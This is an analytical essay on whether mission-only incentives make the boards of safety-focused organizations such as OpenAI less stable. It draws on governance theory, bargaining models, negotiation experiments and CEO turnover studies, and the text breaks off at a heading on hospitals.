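# Do Mission-Only Incentives Make the Governance of Safety-Focused Organizations Less Stable?

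## The claim and how to test it

An organization has mission-only incentives when the people who govern it have no financial stake in it and must serve only a stated purpose. A financial stake is anything that gains or loses value with the organization's commercial success, such as shares, options or profit-linked pay. Most charities have boards that work under mission-only incentives. The nonprofit sector, which includes most universities and hospital systems, accounts for roughly 4 percent of the American economy, according to Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*.

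OpenAI began as a nonprofit and kept a nonprofit board in charge when it took in investors. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Many people concluded that directors with nothing to lose financially will act recklessly or fall out with each other, so somebody with money at risk should sit on the board. If they are right, that is bad news for any AI company that relies on such directors to stop a dangerous model.

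### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors is a small group that oversees an organization's managers. It hires, pays and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions but leaves daily operations to the executives. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's investors lacked this power.

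Shareholders hold this power because they are paid last. Suppliers, employees and lenders have contracts that fix what the company owes them. Shareholders get whatever remains, if anything, so economists call them the residual claimants. Every dollar that managers waste reduces what is left for shareholders, which gives them a motive to watch the managers. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, describe shareholder monitoring and control as the core of the system that developed to limit "agency costs", the losses that arise when managers serve themselves.

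A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can charge for its services, run a surplus and pay good salaries, but the non-distribution constraint forbids it from giving the surplus to the people who control it. A scholar writing for The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains that board members of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings. US rules also limit what a charity may pay executives and others in financial control, according to Bloomberg Law. Some nonprofits have members who elect the directors, but more typically the board is self-perpetuating, meaning the directors choose their own successors. State attorneys general can intervene, though Hwang and Lund note that they usually lack the money for real oversight.

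Nonprofit directors do have legal duties. A management scholar writing for Digital Planet, also at Tufts, lists the usual ones as obedience to the mission, care in making decisions, and loyalty, which includes avoiding conflicts of interest. Under the duty of loyalty, a director who stands to make money from the organization's products has a conflict to declare. So the critics of OpenAI's board wanted directors to have the kind of financial interest that people who run charities regard as a conflict.

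A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a mission in its charter. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that neither the statute nor case law specifies how directors should strike that balance when the interests conflict. A writer in Lawfare adds that benefit corporations lack strong mechanisms to keep profit from overriding the social goal. A PBC still has shareholders, and its legal status alone does not make anyone's incentives mission-only.

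### Who holds the stake

Incentives apply to people, so an organization can have mission-only incentives for some groups and not for others. The table shows how much this varies by group.

| | Outside directors | Chief executive | Staff | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company | Often, through share-linked pay | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Nonprofit hospital or university | No | Pay within legal limits, no shares | Pay, no shares | None exist |
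| Listed company under an enterprise foundation (a nonprofit that controls a business) | Foundation's directors usually not | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| OpenAI in 2023 | No | No shares | Yes | Yes, with capped returns |

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a company that employees and investors partly owned, with Microsoft holding 49 percent. The earliest investors could earn up to about 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Accounts differ on whether directors could hold a financial interest. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, reported that none could. Fried and Reiter write that a minority of the board could but the independent directors could not, and that the directors apparently owned little or nothing.

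The outside directors and, as far as shares go, Altman had mission-only incentives. The staff and investors, whose resistance undid the board's decision, had money at stake. The episode therefore shows what happened when directors without a financial stake overruled many people who had one, not what happens when nobody has one.

### Who made the claim, and who made the opposite one

The analyst Ben Thompson stated the claim most plainly that same weekend, in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*. He wrote that answering to shareholders holds "messianic impulses" in check, that Altman's lack of equity had made Thompson more nervous than relieved, and that the structure made OpenAI "a fundamentally unstable entity to make deals with". He also granted that the board was doing its job, since its charter put the mission above profit. But he explained the board's defeat differently,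 saying that the nonprofit had no capital of its own and depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote that "the wrong boards can damage companies" and blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation. Semafor reported that he had played down concerns about corporate structure less than a week before the dismissal, so his complaint was about the directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted changes to the governance. Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino that people who supply so much capital would normally have some say in how it is used. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* recalled that Microsoft's president had praised OpenAI's nonprofit form at a conference in Paris a week before the dismissal,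 and described the board as "answerable only to itself". In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen attribute the friction on the board to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company.

Fried and Reiter have since made the fullest case. They study "mission guardians", self-appointed people with power to override investors for the sake of a mission. Guardians lack accountability because investors cannot replace them. They also lack incentives to pursue the mission well, because "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended for anyone to reward by formula. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may do too much, harming both investors and their own cause. They doubt that either of their two main cases, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, would have melted down if people with value at risk had appointed the directors.

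In that last sentence, the value at risk belongs to whoever appoints the directors, and the directors themselves need not own shares. A footnote makes a weaker claim about shares, that OpenAI's directors might have cared about profits if they had owned equity. The same slogan therefore covers two proposals, giving directors a financial stake and giving investors the power to remove directors. Only the first would end mission-only incentives. Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI employees founded, adopted the second. It has mission guardians and a removal clause that lets a large majority of shareholders end the guardians' powers.

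The opposite argument, that money destabilizes these organizations, is older and, among legal scholars, more common. Fried and Reiter themselves call it the "standard critique": guardians will do too little because founders, investors and equity-paid employees will wear them down. The *Harvard Law Review* made this argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, part of *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which attributes Altman's return to a powerful investor-supplier and an irreplaceable workforce. Roberto Tallarita, whose essay Jotwell reviewed, sees a clash between profit and social goals that conventional governance cannot settle. A columnist in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* more angrily described rich men defanging a nonprofit. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits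 clash*, quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine making a similar point, that the board had the governance rights and the investors had the money. Legal scholars and former OpenAI staff expressed the same concern in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), which asked two attorneys general to keep the charity in control.

Hwang and Lund go further and argue that the absence of shareholders can make an organization more stable. Nobody can take over a nonprofit by buying its shares, no activist investor can campaign to replace its board, and no one expects a dividend, so it can save for bad years. They think the weak spot is the blended entity, a mission-driven parent with outside investors underneath, because shareholders can undermine stability even when they have few control rights. They attribute the 2023 dismissal to personalities and bruised egos, and they interpret the staff revolt as employees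 defending the mission. That interpretation of the revolt is hard to accept at face value, because the employees' own shares were also at risk and they would have acted the same way whether devotion or money drove them.

### Four things "unstable" can mean

Executive turnover, the share of chief executives who leave their posts in a year, is the easiest to count. It includes executives who retire or take better offers as well as those the board forces out, known as forced turnover. Forced turnover isn't necessarily bad, since replacing executives who do badly is part of a board's work. Researchers therefore also measure turnover sensitivity, which is how much more likely an executive is to lose the job when measured performance falls. A mission-only board could err by dismissing good executives or by keeping bad ones. Hwang and Lund write that firing an innovative and productive chief executive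 over candor would be "unthinkable in a typical corporation", a claim that researchers can check against turnover records.

Open conflict between a board and executives leaves evidence such as lawsuits, public accusations and protest resignations, but most conflict never becomes public. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors of Ben & Jerry's and its owner, Unilever, settled their disputes privately for about two decades before one became public. A study of the company in 2015 would therefore have counted it as a success.

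In a factional split, a group leaves together, often to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did over safety in 2021. The chief executive may stay, so chief executive turnover figures can miss these splits.

Loss of control is the most serious of the four. The board keeps its legal powers but cannot carry out its decisions, or its actions have the opposite of their intended effect. Fried and Reiter's term "double trouble" describes guardians who harm investors and also defeat their own mission as they understand it. Control can also be lost slowly through mission drift, in which a board gradually gives in to commercial pressure and the loss has no clear date.

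These measures can give opposite results. A board that never opposes its chief executive will have no forced turnover or open conflict, so it is stable, but it cannot stop the executive from doing anything. This matters in AI, where some boards have halt power, the formal authority to stop the training, release or use of a model. Halt power is useful only if directors will use it against the executives' wishes, and each time they do, the organization will look unstable from outside.

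A count of conflicts has to include how each one ended. A dismissal that stands is ordinary governance, even if it draws loud protests. But if staff and investors reverse a dismissal within days, the board has lost control, and researchers should study why it was reversed as closely as why it happened.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares organizations that differ in who holds a financial stake but are otherwise mostly similar. OpenAI in 2023 differed from an ordinary company in many other ways. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, listed a small and inexperienced board, a chair who was absent from the dismissal, a clumsy Friday announcement, and a failure to warn investors. Directors with large shareholdings could have made the same mistakes. The company's for-profit arm was also only four years old, its product had become a worldwide success within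 a year, its chief executive was a cofounder with a loyal staff, and one investor supplied the data centers on which all its models ran. Any of these could have made the dismissal fail even if the directors had held shares.

A test needs to separate the effect of the financial stake from the effects of size, age, founder power and funding, and also from removability, which Fried and Reiter's argument combines with the stake. Organizations also don't choose their legal form at random. Hwang and Lund observe that low-margin businesses such as schools and makers of generic drugs tend to suit the pure nonprofit form, while businesses that need a lot of capital put a nonprofit on top of a company with investors. A raw comparison of nonprofits with firms would therefore partly reflect differences between industries, such as education and software.

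Hospitals offer a better comparison because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals do the same work. Hwang and Lund cite research by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, which found that 0.9 percent of for-profit hospitals close in an average year, compared with about 0.2 percent of nonprofit ones. Closure is not one of the four kinds of instability, and a hospital can survive under a very bad board. But the finding is the right kind of comparison, because it gives a yearly rate for both groups within one industry.

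Famous cases are not enough to estimate how often these structures break down. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have seen only two firms whose guardians investors could not remove, and both suffered breakdowns. Ben & Jerry's ran for 21 years under its arrangement before its breakdown in 2021, and OpenAI ran for about four years after 2019, which makes two breakdowns in roughly 25 organization-years. If the yearly risk were constant, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one breakdown a century to one every three and a half years, so the structure could be either sturdy or very fragile.

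The choice of cases is another problem. Fried and Reiter look only at firms whose missions were sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start. They exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey, where the controlling foundation or trust wants much the same as the investors, and Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors. That is sensible for a study of built-in conflict, but it leaves out organizations where directors without a financial stake have served for decades without open conflict. The remaining cases therefore cannot show whether the lack of a stake causes the instability. Denmark alone has about 1,400 enterprise foundations, and boards without dismissals or disputes get little news coverage.

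The favorable examples are also a selected sample, since Hwang and Lund's list of thriving nonprofit enterprises, which includes IKEA, Rolex and Carlsberg, contains only survivors. In a footnote on foundation-owned banks, they note that only six of the seventeen savings associations that became stock corporations after 1988 lasted to 2009. And if a board gives in to its chief executive in private, this won't show up in headlines or turnover figures, so a long record without scandal is weak evidence that the directors are still in charge.

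## How financial stakes affect agreement on a board

People who want directors to own shares seldom explain how this would prevent disagreements. Economists have described four ways money could make an organization more stable. It could give directors a common, measurable goal, let them settle disagreements with payments, give someone a reason to monitor the managers, and let outsiders replace a bad board. Only some of these require directors to own a stake in the organization.

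### A common measure of success

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, studied why investors own some firms while farmers, customers or employees own others. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, restated the argument of his 1996 book. He defines owners as those who have both the formal right to control a firm and the right to its net earnings. When several people share ownership, he argues, they spend time informing one another, arguing, and making and breaking coalitions. They may also decide badly, because a majority vote follows the middle voter even when the minority would lose more than the majority gains, and because well-informed owners or those who control the agenda can tilt the result. Both problems get worse as the owners' interests diverge.

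Hansmann bases his argument on which kinds of firms are common. Partnerships between two people with different interests, such as an investor and a manager, are common, and he infers that two people can negotiate. Larger groups of owners nearly always have the same interests. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, giving up the safety of diversification so that members agree. Some leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, which removed any financial reward for productivity but left the partners little to fight over. Franchisees jointly own many hardware and grocery chains but few fast-food chains. Hansmann thinks this is probably because a fast-food chain must punish or expel outlets with poor standards, and co-owners find it hard to treat one another unequally.

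In a business corporation, directors who own identical shares all want the price to rise, however many they hold. They may disagree about whether a launch will raise it, but they will eventually learn from sales figures who was right. Directors charged with benefiting humanity can agree on every fact and still disagree about what counts as a benefit.

This is an argument for common interests, though, and money is only one source of them. Shareholders can want different things from one another, and so can employee-owners. A review of Hansmann's *The Ownership of Enterprise* gives the example of older workers, who may prefer safer policies than younger ones. And a self-perpetuating board can choose successors who interpret the mission as its present members do. If the mission is narrow, such as running one school, board members will have less to disagree about. Hansmann also admits that he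 relies partly on "casual empiricism". He does not know whether the decision process costs more than bad decisions do, or whether agreement gets much harder with a third owner or only with a fifth or sixth, which is about the size of many boards.

### Payments that settle a dispute

Suppose two directors, A and B, must decide whether to release a product now or wait. Compared with waiting, releasing now is worth +6 to A and −4 to B. If those numbers are sums of money, A can pay B 5 to agree. A then gains 6 − 5 = 1 and B gains −4 + 5 = 1, so both do better than by waiting. Any payment between 4 and 6 would work.

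If the release is instead worth +4 to A and −6 to B, and A has the right to go ahead, B can pay A 5 to wait. Each is then better off by 1 than under a release. The directors choose the option with the larger total value, no matter who has the formal power to decide. Economists call this the Coase theorem, and it holds only when bargaining costs little.

Payments also correct a fault in voting. If a release is worth +1 each to directors A and C and −4 to director B, a majority vote approves it, although the three lose 2 in total. If B instead pays A and C 1.5 each to wait, all three do better than under the vote.

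Directors cannot sell their votes, since that would breach their duty of loyalty. But directors who own shares split the gains from a decision without any bargaining. If a product release adds 2 units to the company's value and directors A and B each own half the shares, each gains 1. A company can also openly settle a dispute by buying out a dissenting shareholder. A nonprofit can offer a departing executive some severance, but the non-distribution constraint stops it from dividing its surplus among the directors.

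Suppose instead that +6 and −4 measure convictions about the mission. A thinks an early release would do a great deal of good, and B thinks it would harm the public. B refuses a payment of 5 because it would leave the public just as badly off. Nobody can add the two numbers, because they have no common unit. The board has to vote, and if C mildly favors the release, the release goes ahead however strongly B objects. B can then go along with the decision, obstruct it or leave. If the losers of such votes usually go along, the organization will look stable even though they still think the decisions were wrong.

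Directors can reach agreement without money by trading one part of the mission for another. Suppose the same board must also set the safety budget, and a larger budget is worth +5 to B and −3 to A. Together, releasing the product and adopting the larger budget give A 6 − 3 = 3 and B −4 + 5 = 1, so both gain by their own standards. An AI company's board can make many such trades, involving release dates, testing time, limits on who may use a model, and computing power for safety research.

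The reply is good, but the trade can fail. B has to trust that the budget will last, since the company can cut it next year but may be unable to take back the release. B must also think that enough good elsewhere could make up for the harm, so if B believes the release is simply wrong, no safety budget is large enough. Some decisions, such as dismissing a chief executive, also cannot be divided into parts.

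### Someone to watch and someone to remove

Most economic writing on boards concerns managers who waste or take shareholders' money. In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) trace this concern to Berle and Means (1932), who saw self-dealing by managers as the main danger and looked to the law for a remedy. Jensen and Meckling (1976) worried more about managers' perks and favored private remedies such as financial incentives. Neither pair was trying to explain why directors fall out, so critics of mission-only boards stretch this literature when they use it to argue that giving directors shares would reduce conflict among them.

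Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how an organization can survive when the people who make its decisions don't bear most of the financial results. They divided each decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results and setting rewards. They argued that wherever decision makers lack a large financial stake, the organization separates proposing and carrying out from approving and checking. Executives run the organization and a board oversees them in listed companies, large partnerships and nonprofits.

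Fama and Jensen argue that reputation and market pressure do more than directors' own shares to keep a listed company's board honest. Outside directors are mostly senior people at other organizations, and they want a reputation for good oversight. Fama and Jensen thought a directorship was a more credible sign of skill when the direct payments were small. The stock market also puts a public price on the board's decisions. They describe the takeover market as an "external court of last resort", where a buyer can take over a company whose board has failed badly. Dissidents can also ask shareholders to elect new directors in a proxy fight.

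Nonprofit decision makers are "immune from ouster" by takeover. Fama and Jensen expected nonprofits to compensate in how they choose directors, with few employees voting on the board and most seats held by substantial donors who serve without pay. Donors' gifts earn no return, so they are not a financial stake, but continuing to give shows other donors that a director takes the job seriously. Universities also compensate by giving presidents and deans fixed terms, and the end of each term prompts a formal evaluation. Some presidents therefore leave on schedule for reasons unrelated to conflict, which complicates comparisons of turnover.

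Outsiders who cannot vote can still withdraw what they supply. Investors in a mutual fund are both its customers and its residual claimants, and any of them can cash out on demand. Fama and Jensen call this a partial takeover because it takes assets out of the managers' control. Staff, donors and suppliers can similarly withdraw labor, money or goods from a nonprofit, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do with their labor in 2023.

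Fama and Jensen's account supports making boards removable much more than giving directors shares. Fried and Reiter's complaint that investors cannot replace mission guardians belongs to the same tradition. Shareholders who can remove directors can end a deadlock by voting out one faction. But this power also gives investors final authority, so they could replace a board for halting a profitable product, even if the mission required the halt.

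### Why boards without owners may change too little

The same theory also gives a reason to expect mission-only boards to be too stable. In *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies*, Thomsen and Hansmann (2013) explain why for enterprise foundations, whose directors receive a flat annual fee and cannot be removed by a proxy fight or hostile purchase. They call these directors "thoroughly entrenched".

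When an executive under a mission-only board performs badly, no outsider can force a change. The directors gain nothing financially from better results, confronting the executive takes time and loses them goodwill, and much of what they know about the organization comes from the executive's reports. Financial trouble may not force a change either because, as Hansmann points out, a nonprofit can survive indefinitely on a zero return. Executive turnover should therefore be lower and less sensitive to performance.

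Critics of OpenAI's board drew the opposite conclusion, that directors who answer to nobody will act rashly. Both conclusions could be right if boards behave differently at different times. A board that never deals with small problems might have many quiet years and then face a problem large enough to cause a crisis. This pattern is only a guess, but it would produce low average turnover and a few spectacular failures.

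The entrenchment theory also has a problem, because it predicts too much damage. If entrenched directors neglected their duties, the companies they control should do badly. But Thomsen and Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies in the Nordic countries were about as profitable as others, though they grew more slowly and took less risk. Hwang and Lund argue more generally that leading theories fail to explain why nonprofit business thrives without shareholder control. Directors' interest in a reputation for good oversight can't be the whole explanation. Thomsen and Hansmann note that directors of Danish enterprise foundations are 64 on average, about ten years older than directors of investor-owned companies, and too old to be trying to impress their next employer.

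*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) suggests that directors who govern such firms come to identify with their role as the founder's deputies. If so, a director can have a strong motive without a financial stake. But that motive becomes less steady as the role becomes less clear, and carrying on a founder's brewery is a much clearer job than benefiting humanity.

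### Pay, mission and mismatch

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models what happens when people care about the work itself. A principal hires an agent for a project that either succeeds or fails. The agent chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of success. Effort costs the agent *e*²/2. The principal cannot observe effort, and so pays a minimum wage plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the principal and, apart from any pay, θ to the agent. θ is largest when the two share a mission, smaller when their missions differ, and zero when the agent cares only about money.

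The agent gains *b* + θ from success, so the agent's best effort is *e* = *b* + θ. The principal then picks the bonus that maximizes (π − *b*)(*b* + θ), the profit from success after the bonus multiplied by the chance of success. If the agent has poor alternatives and values success less than the principal does, the best bonus is (π − θ)/2 and effort is (π + θ)/2. The table shows the results for an invented case with π = 0.6.

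| Agent | Value of success to the agent (θ) | Bonus | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the principal's mission | 0.3 | 0.15 | 45% |
| Holds a different mission | 0.1 | 0.25 | 35% |
| Cares only about money | 0 | 0.30 | 30% |

The agent who shares the mission is much more likely to succeed than the agent who cares only about money, and earns half the bonus. When the principal and agent are mismatched, the principal pays a larger bonus and still gets less effort. This supports the view that money can ease disagreement, but pay makes up for only part of it.

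A principal and an agent can benefit from compromising on the mission if they can agree on it in advance. In Besley and Ghatak's example, each side loses more and more as the mission moves away from its ideal, and the best choice is the midpoint between the two ideals. This compromise reduces the bonus the principal has to pay and increases effort, though Besley and Ghatak add that it is no substitute for hiring an agent who already agreed with the principal.

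The model also implies that replacing a leader is especially disruptive in a mission organization. Besley and Ghatak give the example of a public agency after an election, where staff who joined under the old mission lose motivation and morale recovers only as people who like the new mission replace them. Reform is harder for a similar reason. A profit-seeking firm adopts any change that raises the principal's payoff, but a mission organization must also account for the motivation its staff would lose, so it may reject changes that look financially worthwhile.

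In Besley and Ghatak's model, when schools set their own curricula instead of all teaching the same middle-of-the-road one required by the government, teachers move to schools they agree with and effort rises at every school. By the same logic, when a faction leaves to found a rival, both organizations may work better afterwards, even though counting splits would make this look like instability.

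Besley and Ghatak concede that their view of competition may be too optimistic, because missions can harm society and separate schools can divide it. Their model has one principal and one agent, and each knows exactly what the other believes. It has no board, and an unhappy agent only works less hard. The model therefore explains why disagreement is harmful, but not when it becomes a public fight.

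### Experiments on values and interests

Psychologists have tested whether disputes over values are harder to settle than disputes over interests, such as money or other resources. Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen (2000), in *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions*, ran three studies comparing negotiations over interests, over problems of fact or reasoning, and over values. In the first study, people negotiating over interests were more convinced that one side's gain is the other's loss, and less motivated to cooperate, than people negotiating over values. In the second, however, people negotiating over interests made more trade-offs and reached higher combined outcomes for the two sides. A field study found the same.

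A board that responds to a dispute about its mission by scheduling another meeting may gain little. Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, put negotiators under low or high time pressure. Those with more time got stuck early more often. Those negotiating over interests then switched to solving the problem together, but those negotiating over values did not.

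How the parties regard each other seems to matter more. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?* (Harinck and Druckman, 2017), 127 pairs negotiated over either resources or values, some after one of three exercises and the others after none. Pairs negotiating over values generally reached lower joint outcomes, but they did better than pairs negotiating over resources when negotiators had first affirmed the other party by thinking positively about them. Exercises that encouraged a shared identity or drew attention to transaction costs did not help.

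In *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) had 253 people negotiate online with a simulated counterpart, in a task designed to give everyone roughly the same objective result. People negotiating over values rated that result worse than people negotiating over what they stood to gain, and had less respect for the counterpart as an equal. A short exercise that encouraged curiosity and collaboration narrowed the gap in how people felt, but it did not lead the people with values at stake to make more trade-offs. B could therefore benefit objectively from the package deal with A and still leave the meeting thinking less of A.

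Schuster and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that people with values at stake try to limit the harm on each issue rather than trade one issue for another. In the invented example, such a board might settle for half the release and half the budget increase. If half of each is worth half as much as the whole, A gets 1.5 and B gets 0.5, compared with 3 and 1 from the full trade.

These were short tasks, and directors who will see each other for years have more reason to get along. The issues in a laboratory also mean little to most participants. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, dealt with this problem by surveying people about a conflict they were living through. They asked 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All opposed the compromises,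 and some were moral absolutists, who rejected them however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

Ginges and colleagues randomly assigned participants to consider one of three peace deals. The first required their side to give up something important in return for peace, such as Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added a material benefit, such as $1,000 a year for ten years to every Palestinian family. The third instead added a symbolic sacrifice by the other side, such as Israel formally giving up its claim to a sacred right to the West Bank.

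Among people who were not absolutists, the material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but among absolutists it increased both. Symbolic sacrifices roughly halved the odds that an absolutist Palestinian student would report intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence by about three quarters. The sacrifices did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out, so they did not work by making peace seem more likely.

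The West Bank study used hypothetical offers in a setting very different from a boardroom, but its result supports the bargaining example with one important correction. Many people with strong views on the mission will still respond to a better offer, and only absolutists, who treat the point at issue as sacred, will be insulted by it. We can't tell whether directors are absolutists from the fact that they have mission-only incentives. Giving shares to a director who is an absolutist about safety might make them angrier and no more flexible.

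Directors can also shift an argument from values to interests. *Mediating value conflicts*, a Leiden dissertation, reports that people feel less personally involved and see common ground more easily when an otherwise similar dispute emphasizes interests over values. A chair could ask how many more weeks of testing would satisfy the dissenters rather than whether the company has betrayed its purpose. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) also found several ways around the barriers that values create. Schuster and colleagues point out that principles are often ambiguous enough for the parties to reinterpret them. The vagueness of "benefiting humanity", which Fried and Reiter count as a weakness, may therefore give quarreling directors room to agree.

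### What each theory predicts

The table shows what to expect from an organization with mission-only incentives, compared with a similar one whose directors hold a financial stake and whose investors can replace them.

| | Executive turnover | Open conflict | Factional splits | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals and payments, from Hansmann and the bargaining example | Higher, if quarrels end in dismissals | More, unless directors interpret the mission alike | More, because nobody can pay the losers to stay | No clear prediction |
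| Entrenchment, from Fama and Jensen and Thomsen and Hansmann | Lower, and less tied to performance | Less | No clear prediction | Slow, as executives come to dominate the board |
| Matching to a mission, from Besley and Ghatak | Higher for a time after the mission changes | Little while people agree on the mission | More after the mission changes | Likely if the board turns against the mission its staff joined for |
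| Experiments on value conflict | No clear prediction | Harder to settle, and offers of money may make it worse | More, as people avoid those they disagree with | No clear prediction |

The theories' predictions differ most clearly on turnover. The critics' view gains support if mission-only boards dismiss executives more often than comparable firms do, and the entrenchment theory gains support if these boards dismiss them less often and pay less attention to performance. Low turnover with frequent splits would fit both, since a board can be too timid to remove its chief executive and still unable to keep a dissenting faction from leaving. Higher forced turnover could also have a more favorable explanation, that directors with no money at risk are more willing to act against an executive.

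## Executive turnover and board conflict in nonprofits and firms

Researchers have collected records of thousands of executive departures that could help decide between the critics' view and the entrenchment theory, but the records seldom show who wanted the departure.

### Forced and voluntary departures in firms

*Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (Fee, Hadlock and colleagues, 2015) covers listed American companies, excluding financial firms and utilities, from 1991 to 2007. The chief executive changed in 11.16 percent of the 60,816 firm-years (one company in one year) in the data. That figure leaves out executives who died, fell ill, lost the job through an acquisition, or moved straight to an executive post at another company.

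Companies rarely announce that they have fired someone. Fee and colleagues searched news reports for words such as "ousted" and "under pressure" and found signs of a forced departure in only 0.97 percent of firm-years. For companies in the S&P 1500, an index of larger listed firms, they also looked for severance or consulting payments to the departing executive. That test gave a yearly rate of 4.81 percent, compared with 1.54 percent from news reports. Some payments may have gone to ordinary retirees, but the press evidently misses many dismissals.

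The executives' later careers also suggest that departures were often involuntary. Only 5.46 percent of those who left before age 60 became one of the top four executives at another listed company, and those who did typically took jobs with about three quarters of the expected pay. Executives whom the press described as fired found such jobs slightly more often than the others, so the others had probably not left for better jobs. Fee and colleagues conclude that researchers should presume a departure is involuntary unless there is strong evidence against it.

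Many researchers use age instead. Unless the press reports a dismissal, they usually treat a departure before 60 as forced and a later one as voluntary. Because methods differ, estimates of the forced share vary widely. Fee and colleagues, who searched the news, put it at about 9 percent of departures. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, classified 875 of 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 as forced, or 26 percent.

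*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates how many CEO departures would not have happened if the company had done well, without classifying them as forced or voluntary. It assumes that departures from the best-performing companies are unrelated to performance and uses their rate as a baseline. Turnover above that baseline at weaker companies counts as "performance-induced".

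If the best-performing companies lose 8 percent of their executives each year and the worst-performing lose 16 percent, the performance-induced turnover rate at the worst-performing companies is (0.16 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 8.7 percent. Dividing by 0.92 accounts for executives who would have left anyway that year.

By this method, poor performance accounts for between 38 and 55 percent of all departures, about twice the share that earlier studies classified as forced. Even departures that the usual rules call voluntary were twice as common at companies with the worst share performance (13.7 percent a year) as at those with the best (6.8 percent), which suggests that many of them were not ordinary retirements.

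The choice of method also affects the evidence for entrenchment. The rate of departures labeled forced falls from 4.6 percent in an executive's second year to 1.0 percent after 17 years, while the performance-induced rate falls only from 7.0 to 5.3 percent. Much of the apparent safety of long-serving executives comes from the age rule, because most of them are over 60.

Jenter and Lewellen's work also partly tests Hwang and Lund's remark that an ordinary company would never fire a productive chief executive over candor. Jenter and Lewellen examined departures around corporate misconduct, activist investor campaigns, and sales by large institutional shareholders. Performance-induced departures rose sharply around these events, but other departures did not. They interpret this to mean that a scandal lowers the board's opinion of the executive, so a smaller fall in performance is enough to end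 the job. This supports Hwang and Lund on average, since company executives seem to lose their jobs over misconduct mainly when results are also disappointing. But corporate misconduct differs from misleading the board, and Jenter and Lewellen accept that companies sometimes force out successful executives over personal scandals.

### Nonprofits whose budgets shrink

Nonprofits have no share price, so Jeff Diebold and Amanda Stewart used spending to measure performance. NC State's *Reduced Performance Triggers Turnover for Nonprofit Executives* (2017) summarizes their study of 998 American nonprofits in the arts, health and human services. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an executive will leave the job in a given year and starts counting again from zero when a successor arrives.

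Nonprofits whose annual spending had fallen by 20 percent over three years were 50 percent more likely than others to replace their chief executive. If 10 in 100 executives would normally leave in a year, for example, 15 in 100 would leave after such a fall.

Spending is a reasonable measure of how much a nonprofit does. A food pantry that spends a fifth less will usually feed fewer people, and it has no shareholders to receive the savings. Nonprofits also report their spending every year on their tax forms, so researchers can compare organizations as different as museums and hospices.

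Spending does not measure how well a nonprofit does its work, since a director who cuts waste looks worse than one who hires unnecessary staff. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) called budget size a questionable proxy for effectiveness and argued that even a good executive cannot always prevent a fall in funding. A board that replaces its executive after a government grant ends may be punishing them for a loss they could not have prevented.

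Departures could also cause spending to fall. An executive who has privately decided to leave may stop courting donors, and spending would then fall before the departure. Stewart (2023), in *Understanding Context, Moderators, and Implications of Executive Turnover in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that spending fell by about 4 percent on average after an executive left, but not enough to make the organizations financially unstable. Departures and shrinking budgets therefore probably contribute to each other.

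Stewart and Diebold describe their evidence linking performance to turnover as preliminary. It is enough to reject the extreme form of the entrenchment theory, in which nonprofit executives keep their jobs regardless of performance. It does not show whether nonprofit boards are more or less demanding than company boards, because the study includes no companies and does not separate dismissals from resignations. Some of the turnover may come from executives leaving shrinking charities for healthier ones.

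### Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

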